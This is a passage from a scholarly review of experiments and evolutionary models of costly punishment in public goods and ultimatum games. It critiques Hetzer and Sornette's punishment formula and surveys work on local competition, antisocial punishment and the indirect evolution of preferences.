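| 120 cents | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.46 | None |

Spending rises with the price, as the formula implies. But the loss to the other player falls by 70% as the price goes from 10 to 60 cents, while the formula predicts that it will more than double. Anderson and Putterman find the same pattern when they hold the shortfall constant. When the price was 40 cents, someone who contributed two dollars less than the others could expect each member to take 40 cents from them. At a price of 90 cents, they could expect each member to take 20 cents. The formula predicts a sixfold increase.

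The formula assumes a single price that everyone knows, but these players had private prices that changed every round, so they may have followed a norm suited to the average price. The three treatments allow a rough check, because players knew the range of prices they might face. Players took 1.88 dollars per round from each other member when the average price was 13 cents, but 0.38 dollars when it was 50 cents, although contributions were similar. The formula gives the opposite pattern, with a larger loss at the higher price. The comparison is not quite fair, since players in the cheaper treatment could sometimes punish for free, but the gap is wide.

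At a price of 120 cents, punishers paid more than their targets lost, and the formula has no balance point. Even so, 14 of the 72 students who faced this price punished someone.

The students also differed a great deal. Anderson and Putterman sorted them statistically into three types. About 31% almost never punished, 47% responded to both free riding and price, and 22% punished often and paid little attention to contributions unless punishment was free. Hetzer and Sornette assume in their derivation that everyone has the same propensity to punish.

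Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, ran an experiment closer to the formula's setting. Punishment was equally effective for everyone in a treatment, and the players knew this. The group size, endowment and return were standard. Each treatment had six groups, which stayed together for ten rounds, but players could not track one another between rounds.

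| Effectiveness | Average contribution | Total spent on punishment | Total income destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.7 | – | – |
| 1 | 8.1 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 256 | 512 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 202 | 606 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 102 | 408 |

Here too, players spent more when punishment was less effective, partly because there was more free riding to punish. A regression by Nikiforakis and Normann controls for the size of the shortfall. In it, the income that one player destroys rises with effectiveness up to about 3 and then falls slightly. It is almost the same at an effectiveness of 4 as at 2, so players spent about half as much at 4 to punish the same shortfall. The formula predicts a third as much, but the estimates are too imprecise for this difference to reject the formula. Between 1 and 2, however, players destroyed less income when punishment was less effective, while the formula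 predicts that the loss grows without limit as effectiveness approaches 1.

Contributions are a clearer test of the formula. If people adjusted their punishment to its effectiveness as the formula requires, every group with an effectiveness above 1 would be at its balance point, and contributions would hold up equally well at 2, 3 and 4. Instead, contributions fell over time at an effectiveness of 1, stayed roughly level at 2, and rose at 3 and 4. By the last two rounds, 35% of players contributed everything at an effectiveness of 2, compared with 75% at 4.

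A fixed propensity to punish explains this pattern better. Suppose $k$ is always 1/4. At an effectiveness of 1, $k$ is below the threshold of 1/2, so contributions should collapse. At 2, it is above the threshold but below the balance point, so contributions should fall slowly. They should hold steady at 3 and rise at 4. The observed trends in contributions were slightly better than this at 2 and 3, perhaps because the groups stayed together and punishing could bring later benefits. On this reading, the algebra describes how contributions respond to punishment, but not how much people punish.

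Other experiments also found that the price of punishment matters. Jeffrey Carpenter raised it during the session for some groups and lowered it for others, and people bought less punishment when it cost more. Egas and Riedl (2008), in *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, varied both the cost to the punisher and the impact on the target, and recruited participants from well beyond the usual student population. Cooperation broke down under some of the combinations, which is hard to explain if people follow a norm of making up for weak punishment by punishing more.

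Darcet and Sornette had noticed the problem before Hetzer and Sornette proposed their formula. They cited Anderson and Putterman's experiment as a sign that $k$ hardly changes with effectiveness, and in their own simulation $k$ also responded less to effectiveness than the algebra predicts. They suggested that very effective punishment changes the distribution of contributions, so that more than half of people contribute no more than the average. The assumption $a = 1/2$ then fails, and $k$ need not fall as much. In the simulation, this happened only at an effectiveness above about 4.5, so it cannot explain the formula's failure at high prices.

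Hetzer and Sornette describe $k$ as a trait that genes and culture formed over a very long time and that stays constant during an experiment, yet they calculate it from an effectiveness of 3, which the experimenters chose. If people adjust to the effectiveness they find in the laboratory, their punishment should follow the formula when the effectiveness changes, but it does not. If the trait is fixed, a match between prediction and data requires that our ancestors happened to live under conditions equivalent to groups of four and an effectiveness of 3. Darcet and Sornette answer that people have absorbed general norms that they can apply to new situations. To support the formula, those norms would have to include the response to price that it predicts.

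A fixed trait comes closer to the evidence. It implies that spending per unit of shortfall stays the same at every price. In Anderson and Putterman's data, spending rose by about 80% as the price rose from 10 to 60 cents, whereas the formula predicts a more than thirteenfold rise.

### Larger groups

The formula also predicts that each person punishes less in larger groups. At an effectiveness of 3, $k$ should be 1/2 in pairs, 1/4 in groups of four and 1/10 in groups of ten. Because larger groups have more punishers, the total spent on punishing a lone free rider would still rise, from 0.5 per unit of shortfall in pairs to 0.75 in groups of four and 0.9 in groups of ten.

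In another experiment, published in 2007, Carpenter compared groups of different sizes. He found some evidence that individuals punish less in groups of ten, and that the larger number of potential punishers largely makes up for this. This pattern fits the formula, but it would also be expected if people leave an unpleasant task to others when more of them are around. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because punishment was also more effective in the larger groups, which, according to the formula, should by itself have reduced individual spending.

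Varying group size could help to decide between relative and own profit. With an effectiveness of 3 and a return factor of 1.6, the level of punishment predicted from relative profit is twice as high in pairs as in groups of four. The level predicted from own profit is 0.2 in both, with a slight peak of 0.23 in groups of three. Changing the return factor would be an even simpler test. If each unit contributed paid every member of a group of four 0.7 units instead of 0.4, the prediction from own profit would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, while that from relative profit would stay at 0.25.

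The data for such a test may already exist. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports on public goods games with 7,100 participants under 360 sets of conditions. The experiments varied 14 features at once, including group sizes from 2 to 20, the cost and impact of punishment, and individual returns from 0.06 to 0.7 per unit contributed. Participants made more than 15,000 decisions to punish.

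The main analysis covers how punishment affects a group's contributions and earnings. In the first wave of games, the option to punish raised contributions on average from 73% to 80% of the endowment, but it lowered the groups' efficiency, a measure of earnings that accounts for the cost of punishment. In a second wave, which repeated each set of conditions 8 to 12 times, the effect on efficiency ranged from a 44% loss to a 29% gain.

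Alsobay and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether punishment would help was whether players could talk to each other. The next five were whether the endowment started in the common fund or in private accounts, whether players had to contribute all or nothing, the number of rounds, whether players could see each other's earnings, and whether they could reward one another. Group size and the cost and impact of punishment were not among the top six. These rankings do not test the formula directly, because they concern the success of punishment rather than how much of it people choose per unit of shortfall. But they suggest that a theory based only on group size and effectiveness leaves out much of what determines how punishment works.

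## Why punishers are not driven out

Group size and effectiveness also determine how far punishing sets someone back in the competition to pass on their traits. Suppose one member of a group of four spends one unit to punish another, at an effectiveness of 3, so that the target loses three units. The group loses four units in total, and its average profit falls by one.

| | Change in profit | Change relative to the group average |
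|---|---|---|
| Punisher | −1 | 0 |
| Target | −3 | −2 |
| Each of the two bystanders | 0 | +1 |

The punisher is poorer than before but has not slipped relative to the group. With $n$ members and an effectiveness of $r$, the punisher's position changes by

$$\frac{1+r}{n} - 1$$

for each unit spent. This is zero when $r = n-1$, as in the standard game. In a pair, the punisher would move up by one unit relative to the average, and in a group of ten, the punisher would fall back by 0.6.

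In Hetzer and Sornette's simulation, each agent consumes its group's average profit and saves the rest, so the right-hand column also gives the change in each agent's wealth. Punishing does not reduce the punisher's wealth as long as the group's average profit stays above the minimum consumption. If three agents contribute 20 units and a fourth contributes nothing, the average profit is 9 units, and the group can spend 9 units on punishment before the average reaches zero. After that, consumption cannot fall any further, so each extra unit spent on punishment reduces the punisher's wealth by one unit.

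This removes much of the cost of punishing but none of the cost of contributing. A lone contributor who puts in 20 units among three free riders ends up 20 units behind each of them. No amount of punishment can improve the contributor's position relative to the average. Rare punishers still die out among free riders because of the cost of contributing.

Measuring profits relative to the group also does not solve the problem of second-order free riding, because it subtracts the same amount from everyone and leaves the differences between members unchanged. When one member spends a unit on punishment, a contributor who does not punish gains a unit relative to the group, while the punisher gains nothing. This difference disappears only when there is nobody left to punish, which happens in the simulation once the members of a group contribute nearly the same amount.

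### Spite and local competition

Biologists classify social behaviour by its effect on lifetime fitness. Altruism lowers the actor's fitness and raises the recipient's, while spite lowers both. If punishers never recover the fitness they lose, punishment is spite towards the target, even if it helps everyone else.

W. D. Hamilton, who founded the modern theory of social evolution, showed when selection favours such behaviour. If an act costs the actor $c$ and changes the recipient's fitness by $b$, selection favours it when

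$$R\,b - c > 0,$$

where $R$ is the relatedness between the two. Relatedness here compares the recipient with the average competitor. It is negative when the recipient is less likely than that competitor to carry the actor's genes, and harming such a recipient can pay.

When four unrelated people compete only with each other, the average competitor is the average of all four, including the actor. The actor's relatedness to itself is 1, and the four values must average zero, so its relatedness to each of the others is $-1/3$. Punishing at an effectiveness of 3 means $c = 1$ and $b = -3$, so Hamilton's rule gives $(-1/3)(-3) - 1 = 0$, the same break-even point as in the table above.

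Whether punishers are driven out depends on who competes with whom. In *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004), Andy Gardner and Stuart West showed that spite can evolve more easily than biologists had assumed, because competition among neighbours favours it. They also found that earlier models in which spite evolved often relied on an unstated assumption of local competition.

A simple extension of the calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a share $a$ of competition takes place within the group and the rest in a population so large that one group's losses do not affect its average. Each unit spent then changes the punisher's relative position by

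$$a\,\frac{1+r}{n} - 1,$$

which is $a - 1$ in the standard game. If half of the competition is local, the punisher loses half a unit for each unit spent. Only with completely local competition does punishing become free.

Competition in Hetzer and Sornette's simulation is completely local, because agents live, save and reproduce within a single group. The general framework in the second 2013 paper measures an agent's success against the whole population, but the formula they then use measures it only against the other members of the agent's group. Punishing is therefore much less of a disadvantage than it would be for people who also compete with outsiders for food, mates or status.

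Limited movement also means that neighbours tend to be relatives. In *Strong Reciprocity or Strong Ferocity?*, Lehmann, Rousset and colleagues (2007) modelled a population in which offspring often stay near their birthplace. They defined strong reciprocity as a predisposition to help others and to punish those who do not help. When offspring always inherited helping and punishing together, strong reciprocity could spread even if it was initially very rare. When offspring could inherit one trait without the other, punishment was likely to invade a population of free riders only if it directly benefited the punisher.

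The two cases differ in whether there are second-order free riders, who help but leave the punishing to others. These arise only when individuals can inherit helping without punishing. Hetzer and Sornette's agents have separate traits for contributing and punishing, so their model is the harder case. It overcomes this difficulty through fully local competition and groups that become alike over time.

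### Can one inequity-averse agent take over?

In the second 2013 paper, Hetzer and Sornette also use algebra to argue that disadvantageous inequity aversion always displaces selfishness. They start with four self-regarding agents who contribute almost nothing and punish with a propensity of 1/15. They then replace one of them with an inequity-averse agent whose propensity is 1/4. This agent contributes $\Delta$ units less than the others with probability $p$ and $\Delta$ units more with probability $1-p$.

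They then subtract the combined profit of the three selfish agents from the newcomer's profit. Leaving aside the tiny amount that everyone contributes at the start, the difference is $1.4\Delta$ when the newcomer contributes less and $-0.3\Delta$ when it contributes more. On average the newcomer comes out ahead if

$$1.4\,p > 0.3\,(1-p),$$

which holds when $p$ is greater than about 0.18. Hetzer and Sornette conclude that the newcomer has an 82% chance of outperforming the others in each period. (Their general formula, as printed, lacks a term that depends on the effectiveness of punishment, and gives 80%.)

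But 82% is the share of possible values of $p$ at which the newcomer does better on average. It would be a probability only if every value of $p$ were equally likely, and even then it would be the probability of doing better on average, not in a given period. The newcomer does better in a given period exactly when it contributes less than the selfish agents, which happens with probability $p$. The newcomer is supposed to spread fairness, but it gets ahead by free riding on selfish agents. It can undercut them only slightly, since they contribute less than 0.0002 units each.

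Comparing one agent's profit with the total for three others is also a problem, because any harm the newcomer does to each of the three counts three times, while its own costs count once. Hetzer and Sornette's usual measure, relative profit, in effect compares an agent's profit with the average, and it gives very different results.

| | Compared with the others' total | Compared with the others' average |
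|---|---|---|
| Newcomer contributes $\Delta$ less | $+1.4\Delta$ | $+0.47\Delta$ |
| Newcomer contributes $\Delta$ more | $-0.3\Delta$ | $-\Delta$ |
| Newcomer does better overall if $p$ exceeds | 0.18 | 0.68 |

Compared with the average, the newcomer has to contribute less than the selfish agents more than two thirds of the time. When it contributes more, punishing lowers its own payoff by as much as it lowers each of the others', so it stays behind by exactly its extra contribution.

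Hetzer and Sornette say that selfish agents are certain to disappear once half of the population is inequity averse, whatever anyone contributes. With two agents of each type, comparing totals gives the same result as comparing averages. The inequity-averse pair does better than the selfish pair if it contributes less, but the pairs tie if it contributes more, because a propensity of 1/4 is just enough to cancel the advantage of two low contributors.

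Hetzer and Sornette end their argument by reasoning about how the inequity-averse group grows from one agent to half of the population. They reason that if the group is more likely to grow than to shrink at each step, it will reach that size with probability one. They overlook the risk that it dies out first.

Suppose a lineage starts with one agent, and at each step it gains a member with probability $u$ or loses one with probability $1-u$. With $s = (1-u)/u$, its chance of reaching $N$ members before it dies out is

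$$\frac{1-s}{1-s^{N}}.$$

If $u$ is 0.6, then $s$ is 2/3, and for a large $N$ the lineage has a one in three chance of taking over. Most failures come early, since a single loss at the start ends the lineage. Even with a $u$ of 0.82, a lineage in a large population would fail more than one time in five. In a group of four, a lineage with a $u$ of 0.6 reaches half of the group 60% of the time and takes over all of it 42% of the time.

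Repeated mutation makes up for these failures. If each new lineage has a one-in-three chance of succeeding, the probability that 12 in a row fail is less than 1%. A population that keeps producing inequity-averse agents will therefore almost certainly end up with a successful lineage.

But mutation also brings selfishness back. If mutations are rare and equally common in both directions, a group of four in which the inequity-averse type has a 60% chance of growing at each step will consist of that type about 77% of the time. If the chance is 82%, it will do so 99% of the time. Even a disadvantaged type can take over a group this small, and a lineage with a 40% chance of growing does so one time in eight. A single takeover is therefore weak evidence that a preference has an advantage, and how long the takeover lasts is better evidence.

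In the first 2013 paper's simulation, which allows mutation in both directions, inequity aversion came to dominate in all six contests. This is better evidence than the algebra that inequity aversion can displace selfishness, although all competition in the model is local.

### Models that evolve punishment directly

Most evolutionary models of punishment leave out preferences. A strategy such as "contribute and punish free riders" spreads when it earns more than the alternatives, so something must offset what punishers lose by punishing. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* combines two established ways to do this, competition between groups and the option to stay out of the common project. Other models let punishers coordinate or benefit from the later work of the people they punish.

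#### Competition between groups

Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson published the best-known model of group competition in 2003. In their model, people tend to copy members of their group who earn more, which favours free riders over contributors and contributors over punishers. But groups sometimes come into conflict. The group with more contributors tends to win, and its members' behaviour replaces that of the losers.

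The model works because, when free riders are rare, punishing them lowers a person's earnings far less than contributing does. In the standard game, someone who contributes 20 units always earns 20 less than a free rider in the same group, before punishment. For each free rider in the group, a punisher with a propensity of 1/4 earns 5 units less than a contributor who does not punish. If only one person in a hundred free rides, the punisher's disadvantage averages 0.15 units per round. Even occasional conflict between groups can offset a disadvantage that small, whereas competition would have to be fierce to offset one of 20 units.

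Their groups' success thus makes up for what punishers lose by punishing. Boyd and his colleagues found that group competition could sustain cooperation in much larger groups with punishment than without it. The groups have to remain different from one another, so the mechanism weakens if people often move between groups or copy outsiders. The groups in Hetzer and Sornette's model never compete, so this mechanism cannot explain the model's results.

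An experiment published in 2006 by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach offers some support for the idea that groups with punishment attract people. Participants repeatedly chose between a group whose members could punish each other and one without punishment. Most chose the group without punishment at first, but almost everyone eventually moved to the other, where contributions were high. This was voluntary migration rather than conquest, and participants could see how much better the other group was doing.

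#### Coordinated punishment

Group competition does little for punishers when they are rare, because a single punisher among many free riders loses a lot by punishing and has little effect. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (2010), Boyd, Gintis and Bowles addressed this problem by letting punishers check that they have enough support before acting. Members willing to punish first send a signal, at a small loss to themselves, and punish only if enough others have signalled too. The punishers' total loss from punishing a free rider falls as more of them join in.

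Similarly, in the standard game, three contributors can cancel a free rider's lead by spending 7.5 units in total, while one acting alone would have to spend 10.

Groups in this model stay together for many rounds, so punishers share in the gains when punished free riders start to contribute. If a group has just enough willing punishers to act, any one of them who stopped punishing to avoid the burden would end punishment in the group and lose the cooperation that comes with it. If a group has too few willing punishers, their only loss is from signaling. Punishers can therefore increase from low numbers, and they end up coexisting with second-order free riders.

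People seem to prefer to punish jointly. In large decision-making experiments, the most common preference was to punish someone only if another person did too. But many players in the Zurich and Boston experiments punished even though they had no way to signal.

#### Putting free riders to work

*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) gets a similar result without signals. Its simulations drop three common assumptions. Punishers may let some free riding pass, which limits the fitness they lose by punishing in larger groups. Free riders can respond to punishment by cooperating later. Each individual belongs to several overlapping groups, so a tendency to punish has more chances to benefit that individual. Under these conditions, punishment and cooperation evolved by selection on individuals, even in fairly large groups.

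Letting some free riding pass also fits the laboratory data better than Hetzer and Sornette's rule of always punishing it.

In both of these models, punishers eventually recover what they lose by punishing, so the punishment that evolves is not altruistic. The models can explain why people are disposed to punish, but they can explain punishment among strangers in the laboratory only if people carry that disposition into encounters where punishing no longer benefits them. Fehr and Henrich reject that account.

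#### The option to stay out

In a 2007 model by Christoph Hauert and four colleagues, players can contribute to a joint project, free ride, contribute and punish, or stay out and live on a small fixed income. That income is lower than what each player earns in a group of contributors but higher than what each earns in a group of free riders.

The model is easiest to follow when new strategies appear rarely and players always copy whoever earns more. The whole population then usually plays one strategy until a single player tries another, which either spreads or vanishes. In a population of $M$ players, the chances are as follows.

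| Everyone currently | A newcomer that can take over | Its chance of doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes without punishing | Free rider | Certain |
| Contributes without punishing | Punisher | $1/M$ |
| Free rides | Player who stays out | Certain |
| Stays out | Contributor who does not punish | 1/2 |
| Stays out | Punisher | 1/2 |
| Contributes and punishes | Contributor who does not punish | $1/M$ |

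A single contributor among players who stay out has nobody to work with, so it earns the same fixed income as everyone else. Whether a second one appears before the first gives up is therefore a matter of luck, which explains the chance of 1/2. Once there are two, they earn more than the rest and their strategy spreads.

Punishers and other contributors earn the same when there are no free riders, so one replaces the other only by chance. Balancing the flows into and out of each state gives the share of time the population spends in it. With $M$ players, this share is $2/(M+8)$ each for non-punishing contributors, free riders and players who stay out, and $(M+2)/(M+8)$ for punishers. With 100 players, the population spends 94% of its time in the punisher state.

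When people can stay out of the joint project, punishers lose almost nothing by punishing, so nobody has to compensate them. They spread when everyone has opted out and there are no free riders to punish. Second-order free riders, who contribute but do not punish, can still replace them by chance, and free riders then spread too, but the option to stay out eventually lets punishers return. Without this option, a population of free riders persists, because a single punisher among them always does worse than they do.

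Punishers stay dominant for a long time only when there is nothing to punish. If people occasionally fail to contribute by mistake, punishing them slightly lowers the punishers' payoff each time, and contributors who do not punish replace the punishers sooner.

### Punishing high contributors

All these models assume that punishers target people who do not contribute. Hetzer and Sornette make the same assumption, although the three experiments also contain some punishment of people who contributed more than the punisher. Hetzer and Sornette call such punishment anomalous and leave it out, but acknowledge that their results may not apply to cultures where it is common.

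The relative-profit calculation does not require punishers to target low contributors. In a group of four, a punisher who spends one unit to reduce the target's profit by three keeps the same relative profit whoever the target is. A free rider can punish a generous contributor and set back a rival without losing relative profit. Local competition therefore lets members harm anyone in the group with little relative loss to themselves. In Hetzer and Sornette's model, only the fixed punishment rule confines that harm to low contributors.

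Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter compared 16 cities and found that many people punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had, a behavior known as antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston, Nottingham and Melbourne and common in cities such as Athens, Muscat and Riyadh. When punishment was available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 out of 20 units in Athens to 18 in Boston. Antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of behavior such as tax evasion and fare dodging.

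These correlations come from only a few places and do not show what causes antisocial punishment. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* hypothesizes that punishment regulates how much people invest at different levels of society, such as the family, the village or the nation. People would then be less likely to punish generosity from those they see as part of their own group, and who counts as part of the group would vary with social and economic conditions. The chapter supports this with simulations and an analysis of experiments.

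In 2010, David Rand and colleagues added antisocial punishment, in which free riders punish contributors, to an evolutionary model where individuals play and compete only with their neighbours. In earlier models of this kind, punishment and cooperation had evolved together. With antisocial punishment possible, selection sometimes favoured free riders who punished contributors, and punishment no longer promoted cooperation. One would expect this result if local competition rewards harm in general.

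Rand and Martin Nowak did the same in 2011 for games with optional participation. Their players contribute, free ride or stay out, and separately decide whether to punish each of those three types, which gives 24 strategies. Selection favoured substantial antisocial punishment under a wide range of conditions, and the option to punish no longer increased cooperation.

The table of takeovers in the previous part shows how this can happen. In the cycle that lets punishers take over, players who stay out replace free riders, and contributors then replace players who stay out. Free riders can block the first step by punishing players who stay out, and players who stay out can block the second by punishing contributors. Each type protects itself by punishing the type that would otherwise replace it, and contributors who punish free riders are only one example. Rand and Nowak conclude that punishment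 is mostly a self-interested way to protect oneself against competitors.

Their conclusion depends on whether people who stay out of the project can still punish and be punished. If they can do neither, the two openings cannot be closed and the original cycle works again. That assumption seems reasonable for someone who leaves to hunt alone, but less so for someone who refuses to help with the village well and still lives next to it.

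### Do people learn to punish from others?

When these models describe culture instead of genes, they work only if people copy each other in certain ways. Many assume that people tend to copy those who earn more. In the standard game, a lone punisher who spends 4 units earns the least in the group and the free rider still earns the most, so people who copy higher earners will learn to free ride, or at least to leave punishment to others. The free rider earns the least only if all three contributors punish.

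Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues tested how learning from others affects contributions in an experiment published in 2017. Information about other people's behaviour never increased cooperation and usually reduced it. Cooperation was lowest when participants could see what the most successful people did. Participants preferred to copy successful people rather than the most common behaviour, and successful people contributed less.

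Burton-Chellew and Victoire D'Amico later found that learning from others works against altruistic punishment too. This is a problem for models that rely on people copying successful members of their own group. It also bears on Hetzer and Sornette's simulation, if one reads it as a model of culture, because newborn agents take most of their traits from the wealthiest members of their group. Copying between groups can work differently, because someone who compares a group that punishes with one that does not may see that members of the punishing group earn more, even though its punishers earn less than its other members.

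## Models in which preferences themselves evolve

Most models in the previous section give each player a fixed strategy, which spreads if it earns more than the others. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a different approach, indirect evolution, in which players have preferences and choose whatever they expect will best satisfy those preferences. Their choices determine what each player earns, and preferences spread according to these earnings rather than how well they are satisfied.

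Hetzer and Sornette's simulation also separates preferences from earnings, but its agents change their traits at random and never think ahead. In models of indirect evolution, players foresee that someone may punish them, so a preference can change how others treat the player who has it.

### A known taste for rejecting unfair offers

Güth and Yaari studied the ultimatum game, in which refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing. *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) uses a smaller version that is easier to follow. Suppose the proposer has ten units to divide and can offer either five or one.

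Some people are selfish and accept both offers. Others are vengeful and would rather get nothing than accept an offer of one, because they enjoy rejecting it. This taste affects only how they respond to offers. When they make offers, they want as much money as anyone else.

If proposers can see a responder's type, they offer five to a vengeful responder and one to a selfish responder, and both accept. The two types earn the same as proposers, so the vengeful type earns more overall and spreads, although its members never have to reject an offer.

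A taste for revenge works as a commitment. Nobody believes a selfish person's threat to reject a low offer, because carrying it out would cost a unit, but a vengeful person would carry it out anyway. Noeske (2011), in *A Dynamic Model of Reciprocity with Asymmetric Equilibrium Payoffs*, traces the idea to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work and to Robert Frank, who argued in the 1980s that people gain from emotions that others can recognise.

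### When other people cannot see the preference

Huck and Oechssler doubt that proposers can usually tell the types apart, since every selfish responder would gain by passing for a vengeful one. If proposers know only how common each type is in a very large population, an offer of one earns them nine from each selfish responder and nothing from each vengeful one. It therefore earns more on average than an offer of five if more than 5/9 of responders are selfish.

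| Share of vengeful people | What proposers offer | Vengeful responder earns | Selfish responder earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4/9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 4/9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The vengeful now earn the same as the selfish or less. When the vengeful are common, nothing stops their share from drifting down, and if proposers sometimes make a low offer by mistake, selection pushes it down. Once their share falls below 4/9, the vengeful die out.

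This is an instance of a general result. Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, and separately Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo, published versions of it in 2001, and Ely and Yilankaya extended it with Eddie Dekel in 2007. *Carrot or Stick* (Herold, 2010) summarises the conditions, which are that players cannot observe each other's preferences and that they meet at random in a single infinite population. Evolution then favours self-interested preferences, or at least leads people to behave as if they had them. A person's hidden preferences cannot affect how strangers treat that person, so an unusual preference can only lead its owner to choose something that earns less.

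The result constrains behavior more than preferences. A population can consist of vengeful people who all offer five and never reject anything, since nobody loses money by being vengeful. But the result cannot explain why some people regularly pay to punish, as the strangers in Zurich and Boston did.

When people can partly observe each other's preferences, the stability of an equilibrium depends heavily on how reliable the signals are. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that even a small chance of learning an opponent's preferences for certain can upset an equilibrium in which each player would lose by changing strategy alone. If the equilibrium gives poor payoffs, newcomers can behave like everyone else most of the time and do something better whenever two of them recognise each other. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that all such equilibria are stable if the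 signals carry almost no information about preferences, however often players receive them.

### Small groups

The general result also assumes an infinite population. In a small group, one vengeful person noticeably changes what the others earn. In Huck and Oechssler's model, everyone in a group plays everyone else twice, once as proposer and once as responder. Players know how many vengeful people the group contains, but not who they are.

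Suppose everyone offers one unit in a group of $N$ people. A vengeful person rejects $N-1$ offers and so loses $N-1$ units compared with a selfish person. But a vengeful person also faces one vengeful responder fewer, because nobody plays against themselves. That is worth nine units. The vengeful therefore earn more than the selfish if

$$9 > N - 1,$$

which holds in groups of fewer than ten. If the low offer were two units instead of one, the group would need fewer than five members. Tastes for rejecting very low offers can therefore evolve in larger groups than tastes for rejecting moderately low ones.

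In a group of five, the totals over all eight games are as follows.

| Vengeful members | Offers | Each vengeful member earns | Each selfish member earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone offers 1 | – | 40 |
| 1 | Everyone offers 1 | 36 | 31 |
| 2 | The selfish offer 5, the vengeful offer 1 | 42 | 32 |
| 3 or more | Everyone offers 5 | 40 | 40 |

The first vengeful member earns four units less than in a wholly selfish group, but the others each lose nine. Here too, harming others is an advantage because competition is local. When a group has two vengeful members, they are the ones who make unfair offers, because they object only to receiving such offers and know that they each face one vengeful responder, while selfish members face two.

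When groups compete for the same resources across a larger population, Huck and Oechssler still find fair offers almost all the time in the long run, provided groups split before they get too large. One vengeful mutant can turn a selfish group fair, while turning a fair group selfish takes at least two mutations. If mutations are very rare, this difference determines the long-run outcome, although reaching it may take an extremely long time.

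The result depends on proposers adapting their offers. Huck and Oechssler also modeled direct evolution, with fixed strategies instead of preferences, and got the opposite outcome, with almost everyone making unfair offers. Vengeful responders can still become common, but proposers with a fixed strategy keep making low offers until another mutation produces a fair one, whereas proposers who can choose switch as soon as low offers are no longer profitable.

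Another way around the general result is assortment, in which people meet their own type more often than by chance. Assortment helps types that do better among themselves than selfish people do, such as contributors in the public goods game. It does not help vengeful people in the ultimatum game, because two vengeful people share ten units, as do two selfish people. Even if vengeful people met only each other, they would earn only as much on average as selfish people.

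### Tastes for rewarding and for punishing

Herold also uses small groups, but his players compete with the whole population. He calls his model a haystack model, after John Maynard Smith's example of mice that live and breed in separate haystacks and mix when the farmer clears the field. Proposers and responders form groups at random, interact for a while, reproduce according to their earnings and then form new groups. Players never learn anyone's preferences, but they adjust to the mix of preferences in their group.

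Suppose a proposer can either defect or cooperate, and cooperating costs the proposer one unit and gives the responder four. The responder can then pay one unit to reward cooperation, which gives the proposer two units, or pay one unit to punish defection, which takes two units from the proposer. In a group with three responders, proposers cooperate if at least two of them would reward or punish. A responder's earnings per encounter then depend on whether the other two would reward or punish.

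| Others who would reward or punish | Selfish responder | Rewarder | Punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

In the middle row, the responder's own preference determines whether the group cooperates. Rewarders and punishers do better than selfish responders here. Rewarders do worse than selfish responders when the group would have cooperated anyway, and punishers do worse when the group defects despite them.

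If a share $x$ of responders are punishers and the rest are selfish, a punisher's average advantage is

$$4 \times 2x(1-x) - (1-x)^2 = (1-x)(9x-1),$$

which is positive when $x$ is above 1/9. Below that, punishers vanish, and above it they take over completely. For rewarders, the corresponding advantage is

$$3 \times 2x(1-x) - x^2 = x(6-7x),$$

which is positive when $x$ is below 6/7. Rewarders therefore spread from small numbers but never displace the selfish entirely.

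The difference comes from when each preference costs money. Rewarding is cheap while cooperation is rare, and punishing is cheap once cooperation is common.

Herold finds that rewarders can make it possible for punishers to spread. A few punishers cannot invade a selfish population, but a few rewarders can, and their spread increases cooperation. In Herold's example, rewarders would rise to 6/7 of responders. Punishers who appear at that point seldom have to punish and give up nothing to reward others, so they displace both rewarders and selfish people. Herold proves that punishers take over from any mixed starting population if the loss from punishing is small enough and the model's parameters meet a technical condition. Otherwise, the population may remain a mixture of rewarders and selfish people.

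These results hold even if players occasionally make mistakes, or learn how to behave from experience instead of knowing the mix of preferences in their group. But groups have to break up and re-form quickly compared with the pace at which preferences evolve. Otherwise, selfish people would have time to displace rewarders and punishers within each group.

A single act of punishment in this model brings the punisher no material return, so it fits the definition of altruistic punishment. The willingness to punish does bring a return on average, because it sometimes shifts the group to cooperation. However, punishers would enforce cooperation even when proposers lose more from it than responders gain.

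### Reciprocity and concern for equality

*Reciprocity* (Berninghaus, Korth and Napel, 2006) uses two games to compare reciprocity with a concern for equality. Players face either the ultimatum game or the dictator game, in which the recipient must accept whatever the other player gives. Players know each other's preferences and have the same preferences in both games.

The parameter $\rho$ measures the strength of a person's reciprocity, and $\varepsilon$, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much the person cares about an equal division when nobody's intentions are at issue.

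| Reciprocity $\rho$ | Lowest offer the person is sure to accept | Gift as dictator if $\varepsilon = 1$ | Gift as dictator if $\varepsilon = 1/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| 8 | 45% | 44% | 25% |

A higher $\rho$ brings better offers in the ultimatum game, so evolution pushes it up to the highest value the model allows. In the dictator game, players give money away whenever $\varepsilon\rho$ is above 1 and get nothing in return. Evolution therefore keeps $\varepsilon$ at or below $1/\rho$, where it doesn't affect what players do. The population ends up splitting the money almost equally when the other player can refuse and keeping everything when they can't. This outcome does not explain why people in experiments often give some of the money away in the dictator game.

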